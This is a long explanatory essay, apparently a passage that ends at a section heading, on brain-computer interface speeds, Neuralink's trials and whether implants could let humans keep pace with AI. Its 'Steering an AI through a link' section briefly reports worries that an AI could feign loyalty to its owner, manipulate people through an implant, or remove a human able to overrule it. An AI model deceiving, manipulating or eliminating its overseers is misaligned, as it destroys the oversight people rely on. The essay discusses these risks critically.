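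Electrodes, which are tiny contacts that measure voltage, pick up the firing of the neurons close to them. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man* describes Casey Harrell, an American with ALS who has four arrays in his brain, each about three millimetres square, with 256 electrodes in total. Neuralink uses flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts, and in 2021 it described a chip for 1,024 electrodes. The cortex has billions of neurons, so either device samples a tiny fraction of them, and surgeons have to choose the spot well. Electrodes in the area that controls the hand are good for moving a cursor but much less useful for speech.

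Software then has to find the useful part of the recording. If each of 1,024 electrodes took 20,000 ten-bit readings per second (illustrative figures), the implant would collect about 205 million bits per second, nearly all of it noise or activity unrelated to the sentence. The software looks for spikes, the brief jumps in voltage when a neuron fires, and counts them over short periods. Longer periods give steadier counts but add latency.

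The decoder is the software that turns those counts into a cursor movement or, for speech, into phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words. To train it for speech, engineers ask the person to attempt sentences chosen in advance, so they know which sounds go with which brain activity. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink did this with Kenneth Shock, who has ALS and received his implant in January 2026. He first said the sentences aloud as well as he could, then mouthed them silently, and finally imagined saying them without moving. The main difficulty in decoding speech is that similar sounds involve similar movements, so the decoder often can't tell them apart with confidence.

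A language model helps to resolve the doubtful cases by taking into account which words are likely:

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words).

The first factor on the right is how well the words fit the brain activity, and the second is how likely they are in context. Suppose the activity fits "bill" better than "pill" by three to two, but "pill" is nine times as likely after "I took the". Multiplying the two gives odds of six to one for "pill", or a probability of 86 per cent. The system prints "pill", the right word, even though the brain activity alone favoured "bill".

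The same calculation would print "pill" even if she had meant "bill". Such mistakes are hard to notice because the sentence still makes sense, and they can be dangerous when the subject is medicine. They also make it harder to say whose words the sentence contains.

Most speech systems run the phoneme decoder and the language model as separate stages, so engineers can't adjust both together to get the best final sentence. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stages with a single neural network that turns brain activity into text. The team first trained part of this network on recordings from more than one species, and what it learned carried over to both attempted and imagined speech.

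Finally, the user accepts the sentence or corrects it. Harrell's home system prompts him to rate its sentences, and at his request the researchers added a rating for "one word wrong". The headline speed of a BCI often excludes the time spent on corrections.

Waiting for more of the sentence gives the language model more context, but it also keeps the listener waiting. The system described in Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* instead turns brain activity into a synthetic voice almost instantly, and its user can stress a word, raise his pitch for a question and even sing. However, the system can't use later context to correct a sound it has already played.

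### Lost electrodes and drifting signals

A decoder that works well in a test may not keep working. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Within weeks, some of the threads had pulled back from his brain, leaving fewer usable electrodes. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), Neuralink changed how it processed the remaining signals and then reported that his performance had improved. Software could make up for some of the loss because controlling a cursor takes only movement in two dimensions and a click, and many neurons carry overlapping information about these actions. Decoding speech requires finer distinctions, so losing electrodes might harm it more.

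Even when the electrodes stay in place, the signals drift. The brain shifts slightly against the metal, the electrodes age, and the measured firing rate of a neuron can change within minutes. A decoder fitted on Monday becomes less accurate during the week. To recalibrate it, the user normally has to follow a set sequence of targets, because relearning the connection between brain activity and intention requires data in which the intention is known.

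Neuralink's participants spent an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the decoder, according to CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company has cut that to about ten minutes for some of them by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings. Most of the recordings had no label saying what the person was trying to do. Developers train language models on ordinary text for a similar reason, because recurring patterns in a huge amount of data are useful even without labels. Neuralink's model turns the drifting brain signals into a steadier form before the decoder uses them. With the model, some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier was still usable.

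Each implant touches different neurons in a different brain, so it was unclear whether one person's recordings could help another. In one test, engineers moved a model from participant P9 to participant P2 and left 99 per cent of its settings unchanged. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the model still did better than P2's existing decoder. The result is promising, but it involves one pair of people, and Neuralink measured it.

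The strongest evidence that a BCI can last comes from the University of California, Davis, whose researchers run Harrell's trial. Their results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Over 19 months at home, Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours, or about six and a half hours a day, and communicated more than 180,000 sentences, which is fewer than 50 an hour. That average is a poor measure of how fast the decoder can go, because he also used the implant to control a computer mouse and nobody talks all day. Being able to rely on the system daily was probably worth more to Harrell than a higher top speed.

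### How researchers score a cursor

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game called Webgrid. One square in a grid lights up, the player moves the cursor to it and clicks, and then another square lights up. Researchers usually score tasks like this with the formula

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time in seconds,

where N is the number of targets. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard with one key reserved for deleting. That leaves N − 1 keys that carry information. Each mistake costs one correct selection, because the user would have to spend a selection on deleting it.

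Neuralink's online version of Webgrid has 30 rows and 30 columns, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. With 900 targets, each net correct selection is worth log₂ 899, or about 9.81 bits. A player who makes 72 correct selections and three mistakes in a minute has 69 net selections, or 1.15 per second, and scores about 11.3 bits per second, almost equal to the current implant record of 11.32.

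Neuralink has also used a 35×35 grid, where each selection is worth 10.26 bits, so a score of 11.32 bits per second would take about 1.10 net selections per second instead of 1.15. A much coarser grid would make a much bigger difference. On a 6×6 grid, 1.15 net selections per second would score only 5.9 bits per second, although a player could probably hit such large squares faster.

The company's other scores fit the formula too. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual range for able-bodied people using a mouse. On the 30×30 grid, that means roughly one click per second, a believable rate for someone clicking on small squares.

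Two people can have the same score but very different experiences. Someone who makes 100 correct selections and 31 mistakes in a minute has 69 net selections, the same as the player with three mistakes, but few people would want to write an email with that many errors.

The score also assumes that every square is equally likely to be the target, which is true of the game but rarely of ordinary work. A user who picked letters on an on-screen keyboard at 1.15 net selections per second would type 69 characters a minute, or about 14 words. At the typist's rate of one bit per character, that is 1.15 bits per second, a tenth of the Webgrid score. Word prediction and bigger keys would help, but the cursor record still can't be compared directly with a fast typist's roughly ten bits per second.

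### The cursor records

| Date | Group | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Stanford University | 3.7 |
| March 2024 | Neuralink | 4.61 |
| July 2024 | Neuralink | 9.51 |
| Before October 2026 | Neuralink | 10.39 |
| October 2026 | Neuralink | 11.32 |

These are the best participants' best scores, and the tasks were not identical. Neuralink doubled its score within about four months in 2024, then added only 19 per cent over the next 27 months. This may be partly because its participants were already about as fast as people using a mouse. Anyone playing Webgrid has to notice the lit square, aim for it and click, whatever device they use.

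Implants still have some room for improvement. The best score at Neuralink, according to ElonX, is 17.1 bits per second on a 35×35 grid, or about 1.7 net selections per second. It was presumably set with an ordinary mouse, since it is about 50% higher than the best implant user's score.

Neuralink has also tried a "teleporting" cursor, which jumps straight to the target the decoder predicts the user wants instead of moving across the screen. This is less like using a mouse and could save time on every click. It should work best when the software has the locations of the possible targets, as it does for the buttons in a program.

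Neuralink itself announced the 11.32 record in a post on 1 October 2026, and added the next day that the score exceeded "the performance of most able-bodied people". According to ETV Bharat (2026), nobody has independently checked this comparison. It is plausible if the range of 8 to 10 for mouse users is right, but that range also comes from Neuralink. A fair test would give a large group of able-bodied people as much practice as the record holder, participant P15, had before the attempt.

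### Typing and speaking

Writing by moving a cursor from letter to letter is slow. In 2026 BrainGate, an American research consortium, reported a BCI that lets people type by trying to move their paralysed fingers as if they were on a QWERTY keyboard, so they can reach any key directly. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes the results, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Nature Neuroscience. One participant, who had a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words (110 characters) a minute and got 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. The other, who had ALS and couldn't speak, was slower. BrainGate's earlier system, which decoded imagined handwriting, had reached about 18 words a minute.

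Speech is potentially much faster. Neuralink says a participant in VOICE, its trial for people who have lost the ability to speak, produced 75 words a minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary in the first week of use, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. University teams had already come close to that speed or passed it, but with far more mistakes.

| System | Words per minute | Words wrong | Words per minute after corrections |
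|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco (2023), speech | 78 | 25% | 30 |
| Stanford (2023), speech | 62 | 23.8% | 28 |
| BrainGate (2026), typing | 22 | 1.6% | 21 |
| Neuralink (2026), speech | 75 | 5.8% | 55 |

The last column is an illustration that assumes the user fixes every wrong word and spends five seconds on each. On that assumption, the two older speech systems lose more than half their speed and end up not much faster than the typing system, which is far slower before corrections. Neuralink's result, if it holds up, is an advance mainly because of its accuracy.

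It may not hold up. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the figures come from one participant and that the company has not published a full peer-reviewed paper or said what kind of task the person did. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, adds that 75 could be a peak or an average, and that it is unclear whether the participant was reading out prepared sentences. Reading a prepared sentence is much easier than conversation because the speaker doesn't have to decide what to say. Neuralink did present early speech data at a meeting of ALS researchers in October 2026. Specialists can ask questions at a conference presentation, but it gives much less detail than a paper.

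Even if the figure is right, 75 words a minute is faster than the average typing speed of 51 but well below the speed of ordinary conversation. By the calculation used for the typist, it carries 6.25 bits per second, against 1.8 for the BrainGate system. Musk nevertheless predicted on 30 October 2026 that the output of Neuralink's implants would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reported the promise and noted that the speech prototype had no scientific or regulatory confirmation. A system that decodes attempts to speak could exceed the fastest speech only if its users attempted speech faster than anyone can talk. To fulfil Musk's forecast, a decoder would therefore have to work from something earlier than the attempt to say each sound, and none of the records above comes from such a decoder.

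### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, in the United States, Canada and Britain. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the company and the participants. Early trials of this kind mainly test whether a device is safe enough to study further. The VOICE trial, for example, has a planned enrolment of about six people. Its main measure is how many problems the device or the surgery causes in the first 12 months, and speed is a secondary measure.

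In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a pivotal trial designed to supply the main evidence for approval. It will test whether people severely paralysed by ALS can control digital devices and become more independent in daily life. According to unwire.hk, participants need a reliable carer and should expect to take part for about 24 months. Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol.

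*Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) stresses that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant. Even if the results are good, the company will have to apply to sell the device, and the FDA's review could take another 12 to 18 months. The trial does not include healthy people who want to keep up with AI. The risk of brain surgery may be reasonable for somebody who can't otherwise speak to their family, but it is much harder to justify for an office worker who already types 50 words a minute.

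Neuralink is trying to make the operation simpler. In June 2026, surgeons for the first time inserted its threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open. Easier surgery would matter a lot if implants ever spread beyond patients, but it doesn't by itself make the link faster.

### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's Connexus implant achieved more than 200 bits per second with a 56-millisecond delay, and more than 100 bits per second with an 11-millisecond delay. The company says this is 10 to 20 times the rates that BrainGate and Neuralink have shown in clinical trials.

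The subjects were sheep. Engineers played them sequences of tones, recorded from the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, and used software to work out which tones had been playing. They then calculated the mutual information between the tones X and the software's answers Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

As in the formula for human throughput, the second term is the uncertainty left once the software's answer is known. If there are four equally likely tones, H(X) is two bits. Perfect answers would leave no uncertainty, so each tone would transfer two bits. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three tones, each tone transfers about 1.37 bits. Guessing at random transfers nothing. The rate is the number of bits per tone multiplied by the number of tones per second.

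This is a sound and, in some respects, strict way to test a recording device. It penalises errors properly, and reporting the delay prevents a company from improving its score by analysing long recordings afterwards. Paradromics took its measurements over ten months after implantation, so the result wasn't limited to the first few days. The delay also matters to users. In the company's demonstration with a Super Mario game, play became clumsy with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay and impossible with 500.

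But the engineers chose the tones, and the information went from a loudspeaker through the sheep's ears and brain to the recorder. The 200 bits per second is therefore a measure of the interface's capacity. It isn't directly comparable to Neuralink's 10, because the cursor and typing records measure what people deliberately did.

The choice of brain area makes the difference larger. People take in information through their senses far faster than they act on it, so a recording from the auditory cortex can capture much more information than a recording of somebody's decisions. Paradromics also turned the tones into text by giving each letter its own sequence of five tones. The letters appeared on the screen at a skilled reader's pace, but the sheep only transmitted the signal and neither composed nor understood the text.

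Higher capacity is still useful, because a better recording could help a decoder tell "pill" from "bill" while relying less on the language model, and could make it quicker and less tiring to use. Paradromics also found that the rate stayed above 100 bits per second when the processing delay fell to 6 milliseconds, which would suit a voice that has to respond immediately. Musk has compared the effect of Neuralink's hardware on the brain to the change from a dial-up modem to broadband, which is also a comparison of capacity. An implant that collected 205 million bits per second, as in the illustration above, would already exceed many broadband connections, while its user still made about 11 bits' worth of choices.

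Human results should eventually show how much difference the extra capacity makes. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* reports that surgeons at Michigan Medicine have given a woman with severe motor neuron disease the first permanent Connexus implant, which has 421 electrodes. The key measures will be her words per minute in free conversation and her error rate.

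### Links without brain surgery

Most people won't accept brain surgery to use a computer faster, so a link for the general public probably has to work from outside the skull. The main obstacle is the sensor's distance from the neurons. An electrode in the cortex can detect individual neurons, while a sensor outside the head detects the combined activity of many thousands.

Meta developed Brain2Qwerty v2, which reconstructs sentences from magnetoencephalography (MEG), a measurement of the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Nine volunteers typed about 22,000 sentences in total, each wearing an MEG device for ten hours. Meta trained a neural network directly on the raw signals and adapted large language models to infer from a sentence's meaning what the signals left unclear.

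The volunteers were pressing real keys, which already gave them a faster and more accurate link to the computer than the MEG recordings did. The experiment is a useful step towards helping people who can't type, whose brain signals may differ because they can only attempt the movements. MEG equipment is also bulky and has to be shielded from the magnetic fields of ordinary electrical devices, so people can't yet wear it in everyday life.

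Training time is another barrier, since a patient may not be able to spend dozens of hours in a scanner. *MEG-XL* (2026) describes a model that learns from two-and-a-half-minute stretches of brain recordings, at least five times longer than those earlier models used. With about one hour of a person's data, it decoded words as well as older methods did with 50. That makes the method more practical, but it doesn't show that anyone can communicate quickly with it.

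Synchron, another American company, avoids opening the skull by placing its electrodes inside a blood vessel in the brain. Paradromics says its own rate is 100 to 200 times that of Synchron's device, which implies one or two bits per second for Synchron. This estimate comes from a competitor and mixes capacity with deliberate output. Still, one would expect a lower rate, because electrodes in a vessel are further from most neurons than electrodes in the cortex.

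Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, plans to use ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain and cover a much larger area than a patch of electrodes. Existing ultrasound methods detect the electrical activity of neurons only indirectly, through changes in blood flow that follow it by a second or more. Measuring many places at once might still provide a lot of information, but a delay of a second would be far too long for the Super Mario game and awkward in conversation. The skull also absorbs and distorts ultrasound, and Merge Labs would need to find ways around both problems. No measured communication rate for its approach seems to be public yet, so its speed can't be compared with that of the implants.

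### Writing into the brain

Merging human and machine would require sending signals both into and out of the brain, and the technology for sending them in is much less developed. Electrodes can stimulate neurons as well as record from them. The best-known success is the cochlear implant, which sends sound to the auditory nerve as electrical signals through roughly 20 electrodes and enables many deaf people to understand speech. It works because the nerve is arranged by pitch and because the brain learns over months to interpret the crude signal.

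Neuralink hopes to do something similar for sight. Its planned device, Blindsight, would send images from a camera directly to the brain, as Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) describes. In September 2024 the FDA gave Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but doesn't mean the agency has found that the device works.

Stimulating the visual cortex usually makes people see spots of light, and researchers hope to build a picture out of many spots. If 1,024 electrodes could each switch one clear, separate spot on or off ten times per second, the device would deliver about 10,000 bits per second. The lowest estimate given earlier for the optic nerve is ten million bits per second, 1,000 times as much. In practice, neighbouring spots can blur together, so the user would receive less than the device sent. Even a coarse picture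 could be extremely valuable to someone who can't see at all.

Engineers can make a spot of light appear on the left by stimulating a particular place in the visual cortex, because the cortex contains a rough map of what the eyes see. Nobody has a comparable map for ideas such as "the contract is risky because of clause nine". The neurons involved in such a thought are spread over much of the brain and differ from person to person. An AI using Blindsight to tell its user about clause nine would have to spell out the message in dots, and a sighted user could read it sooner on a screen.

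## Whether a faster link would let people keep up

No implant yet lets its user communicate faster than a good typist, so people who argue that implants will let humans keep up with AI are counting on future devices being far better than today's. Whether even a perfect implant would be enough depends on how much of people's slowness comes from the link between brain and computer, and how much from the brain itself.

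### The case for merging

Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* reports that in July 2020 Musk gave "If you can't beat em, join em" as Neuralink's mission statement. Merging with AI to catch up has an attraction that better schooling or memory drugs lack, because each improvement in AI would also improve the linked person.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, argued in The Wall Street Journal that technologies that enhance the brain are essential to avoiding a dystopian future (*To Keep Up With AI, We'll Need High-Tech Brains*, 2017). According to Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, he wanted a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and durable devices. He thought methods that work from outside the skull would not be enough, because a device has to record from and control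 individual neurons. He hoped that implants would let people pick up skills and facts without trying, and might even join two brains into one conscious mind. He also told a GeekWire conference that studying the brain should be a "matter of great urgency".

John Horgan, who wrote the Scientific American article, replied that nobody knows how the brain encodes a skill or a fact. He had learned this partly from Koch, who once told him that the brain may use many codes and develop new ones as needed. A crash programme can speed up engineering, but discovering how the brain encodes information is much harder to schedule.

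The AI entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has a plan that needs less from the brain. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he describes a computer that works alongside its owner's brain and starts with perhaps a tenth of the brain's power. As chips improve and the link gets faster, the computer matches the brain, then becomes ten times as powerful, and eventually 1,000 times. Because the two parts have been in constant contact, he hopes the owner will feel that both are "me". When the body dies, the owner loses a small part of the whole, which McConaghy compares to clipping a fingernail. His slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, present this as a second route to superintelligence that begins with humans.

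Under the plan, neurons stay slow and all the growth in computing power comes from silicon. This addresses the objection that brains can't be upgraded like chips, but if the silicon had 1,000 times the brain's computing power, the brain would supply only about 0.1 per cent of the total.

A link that only passed messages would hardly make a person and an AI one mind. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* suggests a closer connection, in which engineers train an artificial neural network to predict a brain's activity and to write activity back into the brain. The network might then take part in the person's thinking and could gradually take over more of it. The proposal is openly speculative, and today's hardware is far from sufficient. *Not prosthetics* points out that such enhancement needs extremely fine resolution, whereas Neuralink reads a small set of intended actions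 through about 1,000 electrodes and Synchron's device has about 16.

### Steering an AI through a link

McConaghy also thinks a link would keep an AI's goals close to its user's. Developers already train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In his scheme, the silicon part would get such feedback continuously from one person's brain. It would start out weak, so the brain could correct it early.

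niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI safer, found none, and worked through the possibilities. The AI could present several outcomes and read from the person's brain how desirable each one seemed. The person could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and object to a bad step. Engineers could also leave a risky part of the work, such as long-term planning, to the human brain.

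Somebody with a keyboard can already do most of this, only more slowly, so niplav thinks a link would make supervision faster but not different in kind. An AI that keeps accelerating would eventually outpace any fixed gain in speed. If an AI's speed doubled every year, a link that made its supervisor twice as fast would make up for one year of progress, and one that made the supervisor 1,000 times as fast would make up for about ten.

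An implant could collect some feedback that a keyboard can't, such as the brain's reaction to an error before the person has put it into words. This might be a rich source of training data, but a reaction isn't the same as a decision. For example, someone who winces at a video of an operation doesn't necessarily want the surgeon to stop.

A link can also let an AI influence the person using it. Jim Rutt, the host of the show, asked McConaghy whether a hostile AI could use implants to manipulate people. McConaghy answered that the silicon part would have much more contact with its owner's brain than with the outside world, but he conceded that it might only pretend to be on the owner's side. niplav adds that an AI with different goals would have a reason to get rid of a human who could overrule it. A link that only reads from the brain would prevent direct manipulation, but the AI would then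 have to reply through a screen or a speaker.

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, doubts that a faster link would help, whether or not people trust the AI. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he argues that nobody should give access to their brain to an advanced AI they distrust, and that an AI that is trying to help will understand ordinary speech very well. He does see a use for implants as lie detectors, for example if American and Chinese leaders wanted to prove they were sincere about a treaty on AI.

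### Recording more than a person means

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the capacity of the interface, the brain states that software can decode, and what a person selects, confirms and is willing to express. An increase in one doesn't guarantee a proportional increase in the next.

These can be far apart, as they are in Neuralink's implant. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives figures for the implant's raw recording and radio link, which are listed in the table with the cursor record.

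| Stage | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Raw recording from the electrodes | about 200,000,000 |
| Wireless link out of the implant | about 1,000,000 |
| The record holder's choices in Webgrid | 11.32 |

The radio is slow because an implant must not heat the brain. At ten billionths of a joule per bit, a radio limited to a hundredth of a watt can send a million bits per second. A radio 1,000 times as efficient could send everything the electrodes record. That would give the decoder better data, but the user would still have to decide which square to click.

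Jiang gives a reason to think that deciding is the slow part. Somebody solving a Rubik's cube makes a few high-level choices per second, such as which face to turn. Practised movements, the sense of touch and the mechanism of the cube take care of the rest. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot to somebody who shares the speaker's language and history. On this account, ten bits per second measures the choices that a person can't leave to habit or to the surroundings. An implant can replace the fingers, but its output is still limited by how fast the person makes those choices.

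He also draws on evolution. Mammal brains vary several-thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals and the brain has to keep time with them. A stream of intentions thousands of times faster than speech would need a brain with different timing. This evidence is suggestive at best, since we can't tell from the frequency of a brain rhythm how many bits a thought contains.

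The time users need to check a decoder's output also limits how fast they can communicate. A sensitive speech decoder may pick up words that the user is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. If it produced ten 15-word sentences in one second, the user would need about 38 seconds to check them at an ordinary reading speed of 238 words per minute. Without that check, nobody would have confirmed that the user meant those sentences.

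Jiang still expects substantial gains from better implants, especially for people whose bodies no longer carry out their intentions. Good prediction can also reduce the number of choices a user has to make. He expects the gains to shrink as devices improve, because the person's decisions take up a larger share of the remaining time. His paper reviews the argument and contains no new measurements.

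### No faster than a telephone

Markus Meister says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he could communicate with it no faster than by telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wasn't involved in Meister's research, agrees that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought.

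Many people feel that they think much faster than they can speak, and McConaghy says this of himself. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that the mind holds countless thoughts at once the "Musk illusion". They compare it to the feeling of seeing a whole scene in detail, though people can barely describe anything outside the centre of their gaze.

Someone who types 120 words per minute needs about eight minutes to type a 1,000-word memo. If writing the memo takes two hours, most of that time isn't spent typing, and an instant link from brain to page would save at most 7 per cent of it. A slower typist would gain more, and someone who can't type or speak would gain far more.

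Nobody has directly measured whether people think faster than they can express their thoughts. Almost every estimate relies on something a person did with hands or voice, and Jiang calls the size of any faster inner stream an open empirical question. The blindfolded cube record is evidence against a much faster stream, but it covers only one kind of task. In a better test, implant users would choose among unpredictable options by thought alone, with plenty of practice, and only the choices they confirmed would count. If their rates far exceeded the best rates for hands and voice, Meister would be wrong. The cursor records can't settle this because those decoders rely on attempted movements.

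Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, has a commercial interest in faster implants, yet he accepts most of Meister's premise. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he grants that people think and act at between 10 and 50 bits per second. He calculates that a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything they wanted to do through a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959. He also says that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thinking.

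He defends high-capacity implants on other grounds. A decoder may need a detailed recording to find one simple decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the number takes only a few dozen bits to send. A cheap headband therefore wouldn't do the same job.

Angle also argues that a bit rate doesn't capture experience. In a game he invented, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop after seeing a cat and into the right hoop after seeing a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, so a paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but most of the fun would be gone. Zheng and Meister had suggested that voice commands to a robot could meet many patients' needs without surgery. Angle replies that people want to control their own movements and see their children's faces. He is right about the bit rate, and his argument supports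 the implants. But richer experience wouldn't help anyone keep up with an AI.

### How much a perfect link would save

Amdahl's law also gives an upper limit on how much a faster link could help. In the earlier example, a person did ten hours of a 40-hour job and a machine did the rest 50 times as fast as before. Suppose the person spends 40 per cent of those ten hours on input and output, such as reading, typing and clicking, and the rest thinking. All these figures are invented.

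| | Person's thinking | Person's input and output | Machine's work | Whole job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen and keyboard | 6 hours | 4 hours | 36 minutes | 10.6 hours | 3.8 |
| Perfect link | 6 hours | None | 36 minutes | 6.6 hours | 6.1 |
| No person | None | None | 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 50 |

A perfect link, with no delay and no errors, saves four hours. Removing the person saves almost six more hours, if the machine can do the thinking equally well. With a machine 1,000 times as fast, the person and machine linked together would speed up the work only 6.6 times, while the machine alone would speed it up 1,000 times.

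The gain depends on how the person's ten hours divide between thought and input and output. If input and output took 90 per cent, a perfect link would make the job ten times as fast. The pair would match the machine alone only if input and output took 98 per cent, leaving 12 minutes of thought. Some jobs, such as approving routine payments, may come close to that, but they are also the easiest to hand over entirely to the machine.

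A link might speed up thinking too, for instance by holding intermediate results that the person would otherwise forget. If it halved the six hours, the speedup would rise from 6.1 to 11. An implant would therefore have to improve thinking to keep people competitive, because even perfect communication can save only the time spent communicating.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, makes a similar point about consent. Let Φ be the brain's capacity to process information, F the information it exchanges with the machine, and g(Φ, F) the amount of deciding that a linked person can genuinely consent to. The function g rises with both inputs. Since the brain can't exchange more than it can process, F ≤ Φ, and so

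g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the machine's power, so the amount of deciding that the person truly authorises stays below a fixed ceiling however good the machine becomes. An AI that keeps improving will eventually pass that ceiling.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that any processing that determines whether consent is valid has to happen in the brain. McConaghy would reject this assumption because he expects the silicon part to become part of the person. If he is right, the silicon part can consent too, and the ceiling disappears. The disagreement is then about what belongs to a person, which improving the link cannot settle.

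### Competition from machines without a human part

The roboticist Hans Moravec raised the competition objection to genetic engineering in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that a genetically engineered superhuman would be only a "second-rate" kind of robot, because its designers would have to build it out of proteins. The biological half of a person linked to a computer has the same limitation. Moravec proposed moving the mind completely into a machine instead.

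Bostrom's doubts in *Superintelligence* are more practical. Brain surgery risks infection and bleeding, which a healthy person has little reason to accept when eyes, fingers and a screen do nearly the same job. The eyes already deliver data quickly, but making sense of it takes time. Brains also don't store concepts in a common format, so software can't simply copy a concept from one to another. niplav notes that Bostrom was asking whether implants could produce superintelligence, not whether they would help people control one.

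In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare augmenting people to trying to build a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T, Ford's mass-market car. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car long before they worked out how to rebuild the horse.

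The argument seems right about the order in which the technologies will arrive. Engineers can redesign an AI from scratch, run thousands of tests and discard the failures, while anyone who modifies a brain has to keep the patient alive and well. The analogy is weaker on what people can do, because they can still decide how quickly to develop AI, while horses had no say in whether Ford built cars.

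Shulman thinks the available enhancements would keep people level with advanced AI for no more than "a few weeks or months". If a brain were linked to an AI, the AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, so the pair would become, in effect, an AI system. He thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thinking. *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) adds that people use more energy than AI systems and take far longer to reproduce, which would put people at a disadvantage if AI systems began to copy and modify themselves.

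The human part might still be useful for a while. The Conversation noted in a reply to Musk that people can do things machines do badly, such as making judgements that depend on context. The reason for including people weakens as machines get better at these tasks. Rutt hopes for something like the period when chess teams of people and computers could beat computers alone. He says that period lasted about 18 years, but that a similar one for AI might last a tenth as long.

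McConaghy accepts that AIs which don't have to stay in step with a brain might win the race. He hopes that linked people will have a head start, because humans control nearly all the world's resources today. That head start could matter a great deal at first, since an AI without money or computers can't do much. But the people who own those resources can also lend them to unlinked AIs, and will be tempted to if those AIs earn more.

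### Two growth rates

Implants are improving, so their present speed doesn't show that people won't keep up. The best cursor score rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to 11.32 in October 2026, doubling about every six years. Speech systems have improved faster. On the illustrative figures given earlier, which allow time for corrections, the best went from about 30 words per minute in 2023 to 55 in 2026.

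A widely used measure of AI ability is the length of task a system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), a doubling about every five months. METR later found that its method had overstated the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, but correcting this changes the doubling time only slightly.

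The 14-fold gap between the improvement rates of AI and implants compares two different things. Bits per second measure how quickly a person can communicate choices. Task length measures how much work an AI can carry through before it fails, regardless of speed. An AI might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or take all night. Doubling an implant user's cursor score wouldn't enable them to complete tasks twice as long. Able-bodied people already have faster output than most implant users, but METR's scale doesn't measure that advantage.

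The two measures also have different limits. If Meister is right, the cursor scores are approaching the rate at which people make choices, so progress should slow no matter how good the electrodes become. Task length has no such obvious limit. A fair comparison would give the same jobs to people with implants, people with keyboards and an AI working alone, and record how long each job took and how often it was completed successfully. Both groups of people could use the same AI.

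### Smarter people or slower AI

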